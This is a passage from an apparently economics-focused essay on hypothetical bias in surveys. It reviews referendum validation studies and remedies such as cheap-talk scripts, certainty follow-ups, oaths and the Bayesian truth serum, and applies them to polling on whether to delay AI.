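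Under all four definitions, willingness to pay among those who saw the survey as inconsequential was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the size of the cut in salt made no detectable difference to their votes. The other respondents would pay roughly $13 to $17 for the smallest plan and more for the larger ones. Mohr and colleagues take this as support for the knife edge, but some of the people who answered "disagree" probably thought the survey had a small chance of influencing the county, and in theory even a small chance should put them on the other side of the edge.

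According to Mohr and colleagues, Interis and Petrolia (2014) found a more gradual pattern, with willingness to pay highest among respondents who thought policymakers were very likely to consider the results and lowest among those who thought it unlikely. They found a knife edge when respondents chose among several options, but not when respondents answered a single yes-or-no question, the format to which the theory applies most directly.

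The bias in these surveys also runs in the opposite direction from the bias in the Tucson votes. At the card show, taking away people's influence raised the yes-share by about 15 points. In the Appalachian survey, people who thought their answers had no influence were willing to pay less than the others. Vossler and Watson (2013), who also checked their survey against a town vote, found the same. The theory is consistent with both results because it makes no prediction about people with no influence. Polls would overstate support for delaying AI if people who think nobody is listening behave like the card-show visitors, and understate it if they behave like the Appalachian respondents.

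The difference probably arises because chance determined which card-show visitors had no influence, whereas the Appalachian respondents formed their own beliefs about the county. Only 40% of the Appalachian respondents had confidence in their county government. Someone who expects the county to waste the money has reason both to doubt that the survey matters and to vote no, even if neither causes the other.

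### Believing in the policy and believing in the bill

At first, researchers mostly asked respondents only whether the survey would influence policy. Many now also ask whether respondents expect to pay. In the Appalachian survey, 83% said their own tax bill would probably or definitely rise if the county raised taxes for the plan.

The two beliefs can have opposite effects. Mohr and colleagues report that Zawojska, Bartczak and Czajkowski (2019) found that belief in policy influence raised willingness to pay and belief in having to pay lowered it. Similarly, Kabaya (2020) found that support increased when respondents read a short text about the survey's relevance to policy before voting, and decreased when the text was about the payment. In the Appalachian data, respondents who believed their answers would influence policy were more likely to vote yes, but belief in having to pay had no detectable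 effect. Mohr and colleagues suggest that the payment belief had no detectable effect because most respondents expected to pay.

The payment effect is easy to explain, because a person who doubts that she will pay is voting on a cheaper policy than the one in the question and so is more likely to say yes. The policy effect, in which people who believe in a survey's influence are more likely to vote yes, is harder to explain. In theory, greater influence should not turn no votes into yes votes, and it should reduce support if people also enjoy saying yes. Something outside the theory must explain the effect, and trust in the government is an obvious candidate.

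A single question such as "Does this survey matter?" can hide the separate effects of believing that the survey has influence and expecting to pay. Suppose 400 respondents fall into four equal groups. The yes vote is 50% among those who hold neither belief, 65% among those who believe only that the survey has influence, 35% among those who only expect to pay, and 50% among those who hold both beliefs. If everyone with at least one of the beliefs answers that the survey matters, 150 of those 300 people vote yes, the same 50% as among the 100 who say it doesn't matter. A researcher would conclude that the beliefs make no difference, although each one moves the vote by 15 points.

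The single question can also fail to screen out some people it should, such as an Australian who thinks her government reads surveys about AI but expects to lose nothing from a delay. To catch this, a survey would have to ask whether she expects a delay to make her wait longer for the benefits.

Dropping everyone who doubts they would have to pay can also make the sample less representative. In the Appalachian survey, people with higher incomes were more likely to expect a tax rise, so a sample limited to those who expect to pay would be richer than the public.

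### Does the belief change the vote?

People who favor a policy may be more likely to believe that a survey about it matters. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents support delaying AI and 40 oppose it, and nobody's vote depends on what they think of the survey. If three-quarters of the supporters and half of the opponents say the survey matters, the believers are 45 supporters and 20 opponents. Support is then 69% among believers (45 of 65) and 43% among the others (15 of 35). A researcher who kept only the believers would raise measured support from 60% to 69% and might think the answers had become more accurate.

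Economists call a belief endogenous when the answer it is supposed to explain also shapes it, or when something else shapes both. In *Endogenous Consequentiality in Stated Preference Referendum Data*, Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues (2017) concluded from a water-conservation survey in North Carolina that belief in a survey's influence is endogenous. They randomly varied the tax respondents voted on and examined how it affected this belief. If the tax affects it, researchers who exclude respondents without the belief would exclude different kinds of people at different tax levels, which could distort the relationship between tax and yes-share used to estimate willingness to pay.

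The best remedy is to change people's beliefs at random. In Iowa, Herriges and colleagues gave a randomly chosen part of their sample extra information suggesting that their responses were important and would affect policy decisions. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference between their answers should come from the information. If the information affects answers only by changing what people believe about the survey, researchers can use it to estimate the effect of that belief. Herriges and colleagues still found the knife edge when they estimated the effect this way.

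Information of this kind may affect answers in ways other than by changing whether respondents think their answers count. For example, people who learn that officials care about a lake may also decide that the lake is worth more. The information can also change beliefs too little to be useful, and later attempts to shift beliefs by varying it have had mixed results.

If the information changes few people's beliefs, the estimated effect of the belief is imprecise. Suppose 1,000 people receive the information and 1,000 do not, and that it raises the share who think their answers have any influence from 90% to 95%. The belief's effect can be estimated only from those extra 5 people in every 100, so the researcher divides the difference in yes-shares between the groups by 0.05. A one-point difference would imply that the belief changes the yes-share by 20 points. But chance alone often produces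 a difference of two points between groups of this size, and sometimes four, which would imply an effect of 80 points.

Other researchers look in their existing data for an instrument, a variable that affects the belief but has no other connection to the vote. Vossler and colleagues tried this in Quebec with personal characteristics, including occupation. They found no sign that the belief was endogenous, so they treated it as an ordinary explanatory variable. The test is weak because only 55 people were in the group that never had to pay. Occupation may also affect how much people care about trees, which would make it an invalid instrument.

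Mohr and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate belief in policy influence as a hidden variable, based on answers to three questions: whether the results would reach policymakers, whether they could affect decisions, and whether the respondent trusted the county. Combining the answers reduces the effect of a careless answer to any one question. The model does not show whether the belief caused the vote, since a respondent who likes the plan may answer all three questions more favorably.

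## Surveys checked against real votes

Researchers can check survey answers against a real referendum. They ask a sample of residents how they would vote on a public good with a compulsory cost, then compare the share who say yes with the result on election day. Few such comparisons exist, because researchers have to find a suitable measure and, ideally, finish the survey before the campaign begins. Because ballots are secret, they can compare only totals, not each person's answer with their vote.

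### Three local measures

Voters in Corvallis, Oregon, voted in a referendum on whether to raise money for open space. In *Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003), Vossler, Kerkvliet, Polasky and Gainutdinova found that their survey matched the vote closely only if they counted undecided respondents as voting no. The election result implied that households were willing to pay $48.89 on average. The survey gave $49.67 with the undecided counted as no, and $75.43 with them left out, 54% above the election figure.

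Suppose 45 of 100 respondents say yes, 35 say no and 20 are undecided. Leaving out the undecided gives a yes-share of 56% (45 of 80), which predicts that the measure will pass. Counting them as no gives 45%, which predicts that it will fail. Undecided people have some reason to vote no, since a no vote keeps things as they are. But the researchers had to compare the survey with the election result to see that counting them as no worked, and undecided voters elsewhere may behave differently.

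The results of AI polls also depend on how people who choose neither option are counted. Based on Politico's poll, a pause would win a vote with 61% if the 21% who chose neither option didn't vote, and would lose with 48% if they all voted against it.

The second comparison used a water referendum in Rhode Island. Johnston (2006), in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, surveyed a large share of the affected population before the vote was scheduled or announced, and gave respondents the same information that voters later had. An earlier version of the study, *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* (Johnston and Joglekar 2005), found no evidence of hypothetical bias. The survey was also part of a real decision, so respondents had reason to think their answers might influence it.

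The third took place in Middleborough, Massachusetts, where voters decided in November 2010 whether to raise property taxes to pay for open space, recreation and protection of the water supply. The town had rejected a similar measure in 2002, and supporters kept the new one quiet to avoid stirring up opposition. As a result, most of the people Vossler and Watson (2013) surveyed for *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality* did not know that a real vote was coming. According to their slides, *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, they posted 2,000 questionnaires to registered voters and analysed 508 replies from people who went on to vote. The tax would have cost the average respondent about $21 a year.

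The table shows the percentage voting yes in the town and in each of its six precincts. The last column leaves out respondents who said the survey would not influence policy.

| Area | Real vote | All respondents | Respondents who thought the survey might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 53.5 | 50.7 | 57.4 |
| Precinct 1 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Precinct 2 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 53.6 |
| Precinct 3 | 47.2 | 38.0 | 46.9 |
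| Precinct 4 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 54.6 |
| Precinct 5 | 53.7 | 54.8 | 62.4 |
| Precinct 6 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 52.7 |

Across the town, the full survey underestimated the yes vote by 2.9 points, which is within sampling error, but in three precincts it was 9 to 11 points too low. The main cause was 91 people who thought the survey would have no influence. Only 25.6% of them said yes. Leaving them out cuts the average error per precinct from 6.0 points to 3.9, which is no more than chance would produce with about 60 respondents per precinct. People who thought the survey had even a slight influence answered much like those who thought it had a lot, as the knife-edge theory predicts.

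Vossler and Watson conclude that the 91 understated their support in the survey. This conclusion assumes they voted like their neighbours on election day. Distrust of the town government may instead have led them both to doubt the survey and to vote no. Their survey answers would then have been accurate, and leaving them out would remove real no voters. The town-wide figures fit either account, because the full sample was 2.9 points too low and the reduced one 3.9 points too high. The precinct figures favor leaving them out, but the evidence is modest because each precinct had so few respondents.

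### Carbon taxes in Washington State

Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and 2018, although polls had suggested broad support. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) cites national surveys in which 50% of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels in 2016 and 68% wanted fossil-fuel companies to pay a carbon tax in 2018. Five months before the 2018 vote, Naked Capitalism (2018) reported polls in which almost 70% of Washington voters supported a measure to regulate carbon pollution. The 2016 initiative, which would have used the revenue mainly to cut other taxes, won 40.8% of the vote. The 2018 initiative, which would have spent it on clean energy and other environmental projects, won 43.4%.

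Some of that 26-point fall comes from comparing different questions. A person can favor regulating pollution, or charging oil companies for it, without thinking about her own petrol and heating bills. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the tax would have cost the average person $266 a year in higher energy prices.

They removed the difference in wording by showing a national online sample the text of the 2018 measure the day before the election and on election day. They asked Washington residents how they thought they would vote, and asked everyone else how they would vote if such a measure were on their own state's ballot. Support was 20 points lower in Washington than among people of similar ideology and background elsewhere. Washington residents were no less supportive of eleven other environmental policies, so a general dislike of such policies cannot explain the gap.

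Anderson and colleagues attribute the 20 points to the campaign, meaning all the information that reaches people when a measure is on the ballot. In 2018, opponents spent $31.6 million, much of it from oil companies, and supporters spent $16.4 million. But the 2016 measure did worse than the 2018 one, even though its supporters outspent their opponents by more than two to one. Several environmental and labor groups opposed the 2016 measure or declined to back it, partly because they wanted its revenue spent on green projects.

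The 20 points probably include some hypothetical bias too. Washington residents were describing a real vote, while everyone else was imagining one, so the comparison combines the effects of the campaign and of real stakes. The votes on the water-safety guide in New Mexico produced an 18-point gap without any campaign. But support did not fall during the quiet campaign in Middleborough. Vossler and Watson sent some of their questionnaires after light newspaper coverage had begun, and those answers did not differ detectably from the earlier ones. Arguments from a well-funded opposition may therefore matter a good deal, although the much smaller tax in Middleborough could also explain the difference.

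Turnout is a weaker explanation. Voters are older than other adults and differ from them in other ways, so a poll of all adults can mispredict a vote. Vossler and Watson avoided this problem by counting only people who had voted. Anderson and colleagues weighted their sample to match the voting population by party and background. The weighted survey correctly predicted votes for the House of Representatives but still overestimated Washington's support for the carbon tax. They infer that people who answered the survey were keener on a carbon tax than similar people who did not answer it. Quotas for age, gender and state, like those in the 2024 SARA survey, would not correct such a difference between people who answer surveys about AI and people who don't.

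Voters also seem to have given more weight to the carbon tax's costs than to its benefits. The 2016 measure would have cut the state sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, yet Anderson and colleagues estimate that the average voter put little value on what it offered in return for higher energy prices. Some may have doubted that the rebates would cover the increase. Respondents who accept a survey's promise that AI will bring cures and longer lives might also doubt that promise if a campaign made it.

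### A nuclear waste store in Nidwalden

The closest case to accepting a feared technology in return for benefits comes from Switzerland. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site near their homes, first without compensation and then with it. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents when compensation was offered, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in a second survey of 206. The amount offered made no difference.

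Economists would normally expect compensation to raise acceptance. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the opposite result by motivation crowding-out, in which payment weakens a person's sense of civic duty. Someone may agree to take the waste because the country has to put it somewhere, but refuse to do so for money. An offer of money could also make people think the storage site is more dangerous than they had assumed.

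In June 1993 the Swiss nuclear waste cooperative chose Wellenberg, a mountain beside the village of Wolfenschiessen in the canton of Nidwalden, as the site for a store of low- and intermediate-level waste. An agreement of May 1994 promised the village 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for 40 years, and the canton's electricity company free power worth about the same, according to Berclaz, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*. The villagers approved the deal in a vote that June. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, a paper from the cooperative, reports that 63% voted to host the company that would build and run the store and 70% voted for the necessary zoning change.

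The cantonal votes went the other way:

| Date | Question put to the canton | Share voting no |
|---|---|---|
| June 1995 | Permits to explore the site and run the store | 52.5% |
| September 2002 | Permit for an exploratory tunnel only | 57.5% |
| February 2011 | Advisory vote on the store | 79.7% |

A majority of the village thus accepted a paid deal, although only a quarter of the 305 survey respondents had. This gap cannot measure hypothetical bias, because the two groups were considering different deals. The survey respondents considered a general offer, while the villagers had a signed agreement that paid a fixed sum to the village rather than to individuals. Money for a school or a road may offend a sense of duty less than a personal payment. The villagers also never voted on taking the waste for nothing, so nobody knows whether the payment raised or lowered their support.

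The rest of the canton would gain less than the village. In 2002 the village again supported the plan and the canton again rejected it, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The organisers had expected to do better. A study of the 1995 vote had found that fewer people would have voted no if the exploration and the store itself had been separate questions. The authorities separated them, but opposition grew by five points. Opinions may have changed in the seven years between the votes, but the study was a poor guide to the second one.

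World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant* reports that the canton had lost its legal power to block the store by 2011. This might partly explain the larger no vote, since people are freer to express a feeling when their vote has less influence. But the cantonal government and the main parties had also come out against the plan, which may explain most of the change.

The SARA gamble resembles Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's second question because it offers people a reward for accepting a danger. Some of the half who refused the gamble may have done so because the question sounded like a bribe. One way to test this would be to give a random half of SARA's sample a version in which a government asks people to accept the same risk for the sake of future generations, with no personal reward.

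### Survey experiments and citizenship votes

A survey can get the overall level of support wrong and still correctly measure what people care about. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by referendum, after sending voters a description of each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes to see how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, changed the result. They then asked a sample of Swiss citizens to judge imaginary applicants with the same characteristics.

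Hainmueller and colleagues compared several survey formats. Vignettes describe an applicant in a short text, while conjoint designs list the characteristics in a table. Respondents saw either one applicant or two side by side. The conjoint table with two applicants came closest, with estimates on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. For example, if applicants from one country received 10 points less support in the real votes than applicants from another, a 2-point error would put the survey estimate at 8 or 12 points.

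This test only compares applicants with one another, so the survey could have passed it even if respondents had all been 15 points more generous in the survey than at the ballot. The result supports the earlier finding from choice experiments that surveys measure trade-offs more accurately than totals, and it suggests that a survey on AI should show respondents two policies side by side.

The Swiss result may not carry over to surveys about AI risk. Swiss voters had judged real applicants using the same kinds of information that the survey provided, but no voter has yet weighed a delay in AI against a risk of catastrophe. Möller and Petzold report in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* that later checks of vignette surveys against behavior have given very mixed results.

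### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Voters favored limiting development in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and certain other developments. Elsewhere, voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The other 13 were presumably proposals friendly to data centres that voters turned down, which would mean people were not simply agreeing with whatever was on the ballot.

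Ohio allows the closest comparison between a poll and real votes. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres in a Bowling Green State University poll a month before the election. All 21 of the state's local measures went against data centres. The poll and the votes agree in direction, but the poll was about a temporary statewide ban, while the measures were local and included permanent bans. Towns that held votes probably had more opponents than the average town.

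The number of victories is a weak test of the 71% figure. If the poll had overstated support by 20 points, a typical measure would still have passed with 51%. But with true support that close to half, some of the 21 towns would probably have voted the other way. Opponents in those towns more likely had a comfortable lead, which would rule out a very large bias there but not a moderate one. Comparing each town's yes-share with a poll that used the same wording would give a much better estimate of the bias.

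The votes are also weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophe. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, noise and the loss of land among voters' worries, and jobs and property tax revenue among the benefits they would give up. These are local harms and benefits, much like those of any large industrial site.

### Why a vote on AI catastrophe would be harder to predict

The surveys that matched their referendums closely asked about things residents already knew. People in Corvallis had walked in open space, and people in Middleborough had faced a similar tax proposal eight years earlier, so they could picture what a yes vote would bring. A respondent to the delay question has to imagine both the medicines she would wait for and the disaster she would avoid.

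The costs were also small. Middleborough's $21 a year is less than a tenth of the $266 that Anderson and colleagues estimate for the carbon tax, where surveys did much worse. Two cases do not establish a rule, but a larger cost gives survey respondents more to overlook and opponents more to campaign about. The earlier calculation of what a ten-year delay might be worth to one person used much larger losses, around $440,000.

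A town can also collect its own taxes and buy its own land, so residents had little reason to doubt that a yes vote would lead to the outcome described. But no single electorate could guarantee that delaying AI would cut the risk to 0.5%.

Campaigns make votes harder to predict, but they also help people form settled opinions. By election day, Washington voters had heard the arguments on both sides, so a survey taken that week asked about a choice they had already considered. People surveyed about AI catastrophe have usually heard no organised case for accepting or refusing the risk. Ideology explained about 90% of the variation in carbon tax votes between Washington's precincts. Opinion on AI is much less divided, with Harris and Trump voters only 14 points apart on a pause in Politico's poll, but a campaign in which the parties took opposite sides could change that. Support could also move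 in either direction, since an AI accident during the campaign might persuade more people than advertising would.

Finally, there was almost no uncertainty about what the money for the parks and water projects would buy. Of the proposals here that went to a ballot, only the Swiss waste store asked people to accept a small chance of serious harm. Over three cantonal votes, the share voting no rose from 52.5% in 1995 to 79.7% in 2011, so a survey that predicted the 1995 result exactly would have been 27 points off by 2011.

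## Scripts, oaths and follow-up questions meant to reduce the bias

Researchers can rarely check a survey against a referendum, so they have also tried to make the answers more accurate. For example, before asking the question they may warn people about hypothetical bias or have them swear to answer honestly, and afterwards they may ask how sure people are of their vote.

The most informative trials compare three groups: people who answer the plain hypothetical question, people who answer it with the remedy, and people who really pay. Many trials leave out the paying group and count a lower stated value as a success. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues found 56 trials of remedies in choice experiments, about half of which included a paying group. Without one, researchers have to assume that people overstate what they would pay. If people don't, a remedy that lowers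 their answers makes those answers less accurate.

### Warning people about the bias

A cheap-talk script is a passage read before the question that describes hypothetical bias and asks respondents to avoid it. The term "cheap talk" comes from game theory, where it means talk that commits nobody to anything. Taylor and Cummings (1999), in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, proposed the method for contingent valuation. Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, had already reported experiments with it to the EPA.

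In these experiments, groups voted on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 to a good cause. Before some of the hypothetical votes, the experimenter spent about five minutes reading a script. It began with earlier results, in which 45% of people had voted yes when payment was hypothetical and 27% when it was real. The experimenter then suggested that people say yes in a hypothetical vote because they would like to see good things happen, but in a real one they also think about what else the money could buy. He asked everyone to vote as if they would have to pay, adding that in their place "I wouldn't throw my money around."

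The table shows the percentage voting yes.

| Cause | Hypothetical | Hypothetical with script | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water guide, New Mexico | 46.4 | 34.5 | 29.7 |
| Land conservation, Georgia | 42.6 | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| Rain forest, Costa Rica | 68.3 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Walking and cycling trail, Atlanta | 21.6 | – | 24.5 |

Averaged over the first three causes, the script cut the gap between hypothetical and real votes from 17.8 points to 2.0. The groups were small, with 33 people hearing the rain forest script, so the remaining gap has a margin of error of about nine points. The script probably removed much of the bias but may not have removed all of it.

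People may have copied the figures they heard. To test this, Cummings and Osborne read a shorter script that gave only the direction of the bias. With this script, 33.9% voted for the water guide, almost the same as with the full script. But even the shorter version made it clear that the experimenter thought people said yes too often.

Answers about the Atlanta trail showed no hypothetical bias, and Cummings and Osborne could not explain why. They did not try the script with the trail question, although that would have been a good test of whether a warning lowers answers that are already accurate.

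### Who responds to a script, and at what price

*Do explicit warnings eliminate the hypothetical bias in elicitation procedures?* (List, 2001) tested the long script in auctions of sports cards. The script removed the bias among inexperienced participants but not among experienced card dealers. Jayson Lusk found a similar pattern in 2003. Dealers know what a card is worth to them, so a warning gives them little reason to change their bids. Nobody has experience of trading off catastrophe risk, so a script would probably change many people's answers in an AI survey, but it might not make them more accurate.

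The script also works better at higher prices. For *Is Cheap Talk Effective at Eliminating Hypothetical Bias* (2004), Murphy, Stevens and Weatherhead asked students in Massachusetts to give between $3 and $30 for signs on a local nature trail. Without the script, 32% of those asked hypothetically said yes, compared with 3% of those who would have to pay. The script brought hypothetical answers into line with real ones at the higher amounts, but at $3 and $6 half of those who heard it still said yes, compared with 11% of the paying group. In 2003, Thomas Brown and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a referendum, where the script worked at $5 and $8 but had little effect at lower prices. They suggested that people asked for a small sum don't think the warning applies to them.

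The Massachusetts result is less clear than it looks. The payments were voluntary, so free-riding may have made the real figure too low, and only two students in the paying group said yes, which left very little real support for comparison.

Most researchers who use cheap talk shorten the original script. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) reviewed 172 articles that printed their scripts. More than three-quarters of the scripts had between 51 and 200 words, and only a tenth described the bias, explained it and discussed its implications, as the original did. Twelve of the articles also tested whether the script worked. Three found that it did, four had mixed results and five found that it did not. Length did not explain the difference, since a 36-word script succeeded and a 392-word one failed.

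Some of these failures may have occurred because there was no bias to remove. One of the five concerned a local trail in Illinois, much like the Atlanta one, and another found no gap between hypothetical and real choices of mandarin oranges. In a further trial, on pollution in Lake Erie, respondents paid more attention to price in the choices right after the script, but not in later ones.

Penn and Hu (2019) pooled 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* and found that scripts lower stated values by about 20% on average. The effect was greater for public goods, when the actual bias was larger, and when researchers combined the script with a budget reminder or another remedy. A 20% cut removes most of a typical bias but not of a large one. If people state 1.4 times what they would pay, close to the median in the meta-analyses, the cut reduces the ratio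 to 1.12. If they state three times as much, the ratio is still 2.4.

### Telling people which way to move

A script that warns people about hypothetical bias can lower their answers without improving their judgement. Aadland, Caplan and Phillips (2005), in *A Bayesian Examination of Anchoring Bias and Cheap Talk*, treat the script as a signal about how far people's first thoughts are from the truth. The price in the question is another signal, because people may take it as a clue to what the good is worth.

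Suppose a respondent first thinks a good is worth $10 to her. The script convinces her that she is overstating by $4, so she lowers her figure to $6. She then hears a price and moves her figure a quarter of the way towards it. Without the script, she would have moved it halfway towards the price from $10.

| Price she hears | Her value without the script | Her value with the script | Apparent effect of the script |
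|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $6 | $5 | $1 |
| $18 | $14 | $9 | $5 |

The script shifts her first thoughts by the same $4 at both prices, but it seems nearly useless at the low price and too strong at the high one. This could explain why Brown's team and the Massachusetts experimenters found that scripts worked only at higher prices. Comparing yes-shares with and without a script is therefore an unreliable measure of how much bias the script removed.

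The larger danger is that people who weren't overstating will also lower their answers. Suppose a good is worth $10 to everyone, but half of the respondents state $18 and the other half correctly state $10. The average overstatement is $4, and a script persuades everyone to subtract that amount. The two groups now state $14 and $6, which average to the correct $10. At a price of $8, everyone would have correctly said yes without the script, but now only half do. At $12, half wrongly say yes with or without the script.

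Cheap talk therefore depends on the researcher knowing which way people err. In two recent food surveys, the script mentions an earlier study in which 80% of people said they would buy a product but only 43% did. There is no such study for AI risk, and people erred in opposite directions in the paid experiments on selling and on gambling. A researcher who warned respondents that people exaggerate how much risk they would refuse would be choosing which way to push their answers.

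### Asking how sure people are

A certainty follow-up leaves the original question unchanged. After the vote, researchers ask respondents how sure they are and recode unsure yes votes as no. *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods* (Champ, Bishop and colleagues, 1997), the best-known early test, compared real donations with hypothetical ones. The donations would pay to remove dirt roads at Grand Canyon National Park, according to the National Academies. Far more people offered money hypothetically than gave it. When Champ and colleagues counted only the people who were very certain of their yes, the difference was no longer significant.

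The method makes sense if hypothetical bias comes from undecided people, who lean towards the generous answer when it costs them nothing and away from it when they have to pay. It makes less sense if people are confident but wrong about what they would do.

In a field experiment published in 2008, Karen Blumenschein and colleagues offered people with diabetes a programme run by pharmacists to help them manage the disease. They asked respondents whether they were "probably sure" or "definitely sure" of their answers, instead of using a number scale. Counting only the "definitely sure" yeses brought the hypothetical answers into line with real purchases, but a cheap-talk script in the same experiment did not.

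It is hard to choose the certainty rating below which a yes should count as a no. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes to a proposal and rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Among those 60 people, 45 give a rating of at least 7, 30 give at least 9, and 18 give 10. If a similar group votes for real and 30% say yes, the researcher learns that 9 is the right cut-off. Without a real vote, these answers are consistent with any support from 18% to 60%. Published cut-offs on ten-point scales have ranged from about 7 to 10, so a researcher can't simply borrow one from an earlier study.

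Penn and Hu estimated in an earlier meta-analysis that certainty follow-ups remove 99% of the gap between hypothetical and real values. In many of those experiments, though, the researchers could see the real choices and pick the certainty cut-off that matched them, which partly explains the high figure. Champ and colleagues regard voluntary donations as a lower bound on what a good is worth, so a cut-off that reproduces donations may be too strict for a vote on a compulsory tax.

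Without a benchmark, the correction can be very large. In *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, Koford surveyed people on the value of higher education and found that recoding answers by certainty cut willingness to pay to between a quarter and a third of the original estimate. If the original was 1.4 times the true value, the corrected figure would be less than half of the true value. People who said yes after a cheap-talk script also reported being more certain, so a cut-off that suits a plain survey may not suit one with a script.

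Haghani and colleagues describe work by Ana Bobinac showing that irrelevant information can shift people's certainty scores. In a survey on reducing flood risk, which is a closer parallel to AI risk than buying groceries is, accounting for uncertainty raised willingness to pay instead of lowering it.

When a question could reasonably be asked either way round, recoding unsure yeses as no can make the result depend on the wording. Suppose 60 of 100 people favor a delay in AI, 40 oppose it, and half of each group are definitely sure. If the question is "Should AI be delayed?", recoding leaves 30% in favor of a delay. If it is "Should AI go ahead without a delay?", recoding leaves 20% in favor of going ahead, and so 80% in favor of a delay. Environmental economists avoid this by letting no stand for the status quo. Following that convention for the SARA questions would make respondents look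 less cautious about the delay, where yes is the careful answer, and more cautious about the gamble, where yes means accepting the risk.

### Swearing to tell the truth

Some researchers ask respondents to swear on their honor, or sign a statement, that they will answer honestly. The idea comes from psychological research on commitment, which suggests that people try to act consistently with their promises.

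In 2013 Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues tested an oath in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, so the experimenters could see how sincerely people bid. People under oath bid more sincerely in a hypothetical auction, and the oath improved sincerity more than real money did. In a later experiment by the same team, people who signed an oath were less likely to vote for a public good in a hypothetical referendum. Thomas Stevens and colleagues found that average hypothetical and actual payments were indistinguishable when people were under oath.

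Oaths have been less effective in choice experiments. Haghani and colleagues found four trials, and willingness to pay did not change in three of them, including one on travel and one on solar panels. It fell clearly in the fourth, on insect-based food. Most of these trials had no comparison group that actually paid, so it is unclear whether the oath failed or there was no bias to remove.

An oath should help most when people change their answers to look good. It does much less for someone who sincerely but wrongly believes she would wait fifty years for new medicines. It may still make her think harder, since Nathan Kemper and colleagues found that people under oath had different thoughts, in a different order, while deciding.

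Honesty priming is meant to have the same effect as an oath without asking for a promise. Before the survey, respondents unscramble sentences containing words such as "honest" and "sincere". In a 2013 study of food choices, priming brought answers close to those of people who had to pay. Later trials were less successful. In one on organic food, cheap talk lowered stated values more than priming did, and one on environmental policy found no significant effect from priming.

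### Asking what other people would choose

In 2009, Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood proposed inferred valuation, a method in which researchers ask respondents to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own. Respondents can make themselves look good by saying they would pay extra for organic beef, but not by predicting that a neighbour would. Lusk and Norwood expected people to base their predictions on their own preferences, without exaggerating them to look good.

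Their participants stated higher values for themselves than for others when a good had a moral side, such as organic beef or environmentally friendly washing-up liquid. In one later food study, values from indirect questions were as low as 60% of those from direct questions. The best test, by Luisa Menapace and Roberta Raffaelli, compared hypothetical choices with actual purchases in a grocery shop. Asking people to predict others' choices reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

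Answers could also be lower because shoppers may think others are stingier than they really are, in which case inferred valuation would understate what people would pay. Grocery shoppers have seen what other people buy, but someone asked whether her neighbours would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for twenty more years of life has never seen anybody make a similar choice.

### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

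Researchers usually cannot pay for truthful answers because they have no way to check them. The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this problem by comparing respondents with one another. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. She earns points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

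The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a survey asks whether respondents would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for longer lives. Before considering their own answers, they all think it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the public would accept. Willing people are three times as common if the share is 60%, so a willing respondent raises the probability of that share to 75% and predicts that 50% will say yes (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). An unwilling respondent lowers it to one in three and predicts 33%.

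An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. If the public is bold and everyone answers truthfully, 60% say yes and the geometric mean of the predictions is 42.5%, so a yes scores ln(60 ÷ 42.5), or 0.34. The table gives the other scores and what each person should expect to earn.

| Answer | Score if the public is bold | Score if it is cautious | Expected by a willing person | Expected by an unwilling person |
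|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both people do best by telling the truth. At $1 a point, lying would cost the willing person 30 cents and the unwilling person 33 cents on average, far more than the 5 cents of satisfaction assumed earlier for someone who enjoys supporting caution. The incentive is the same whether or not any government reads the survey.

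The calculation assumes that everyone else answers truthfully, and that respondents start with similar ideas about the public and see their own view as somewhat typical. Few people would work this out, so researchers tell them that honest answers will earn the most, and respondents have to trust them.

The truth serum pays respondents for sincere answers, even if they are wrong about what they would do. A respondent who wrongly believes she would refuse the gamble in real life earns the most by saying that she would refuse it. If hypothetical bias comes from failing to imagine a choice, paying for sincere answers won't remove it.

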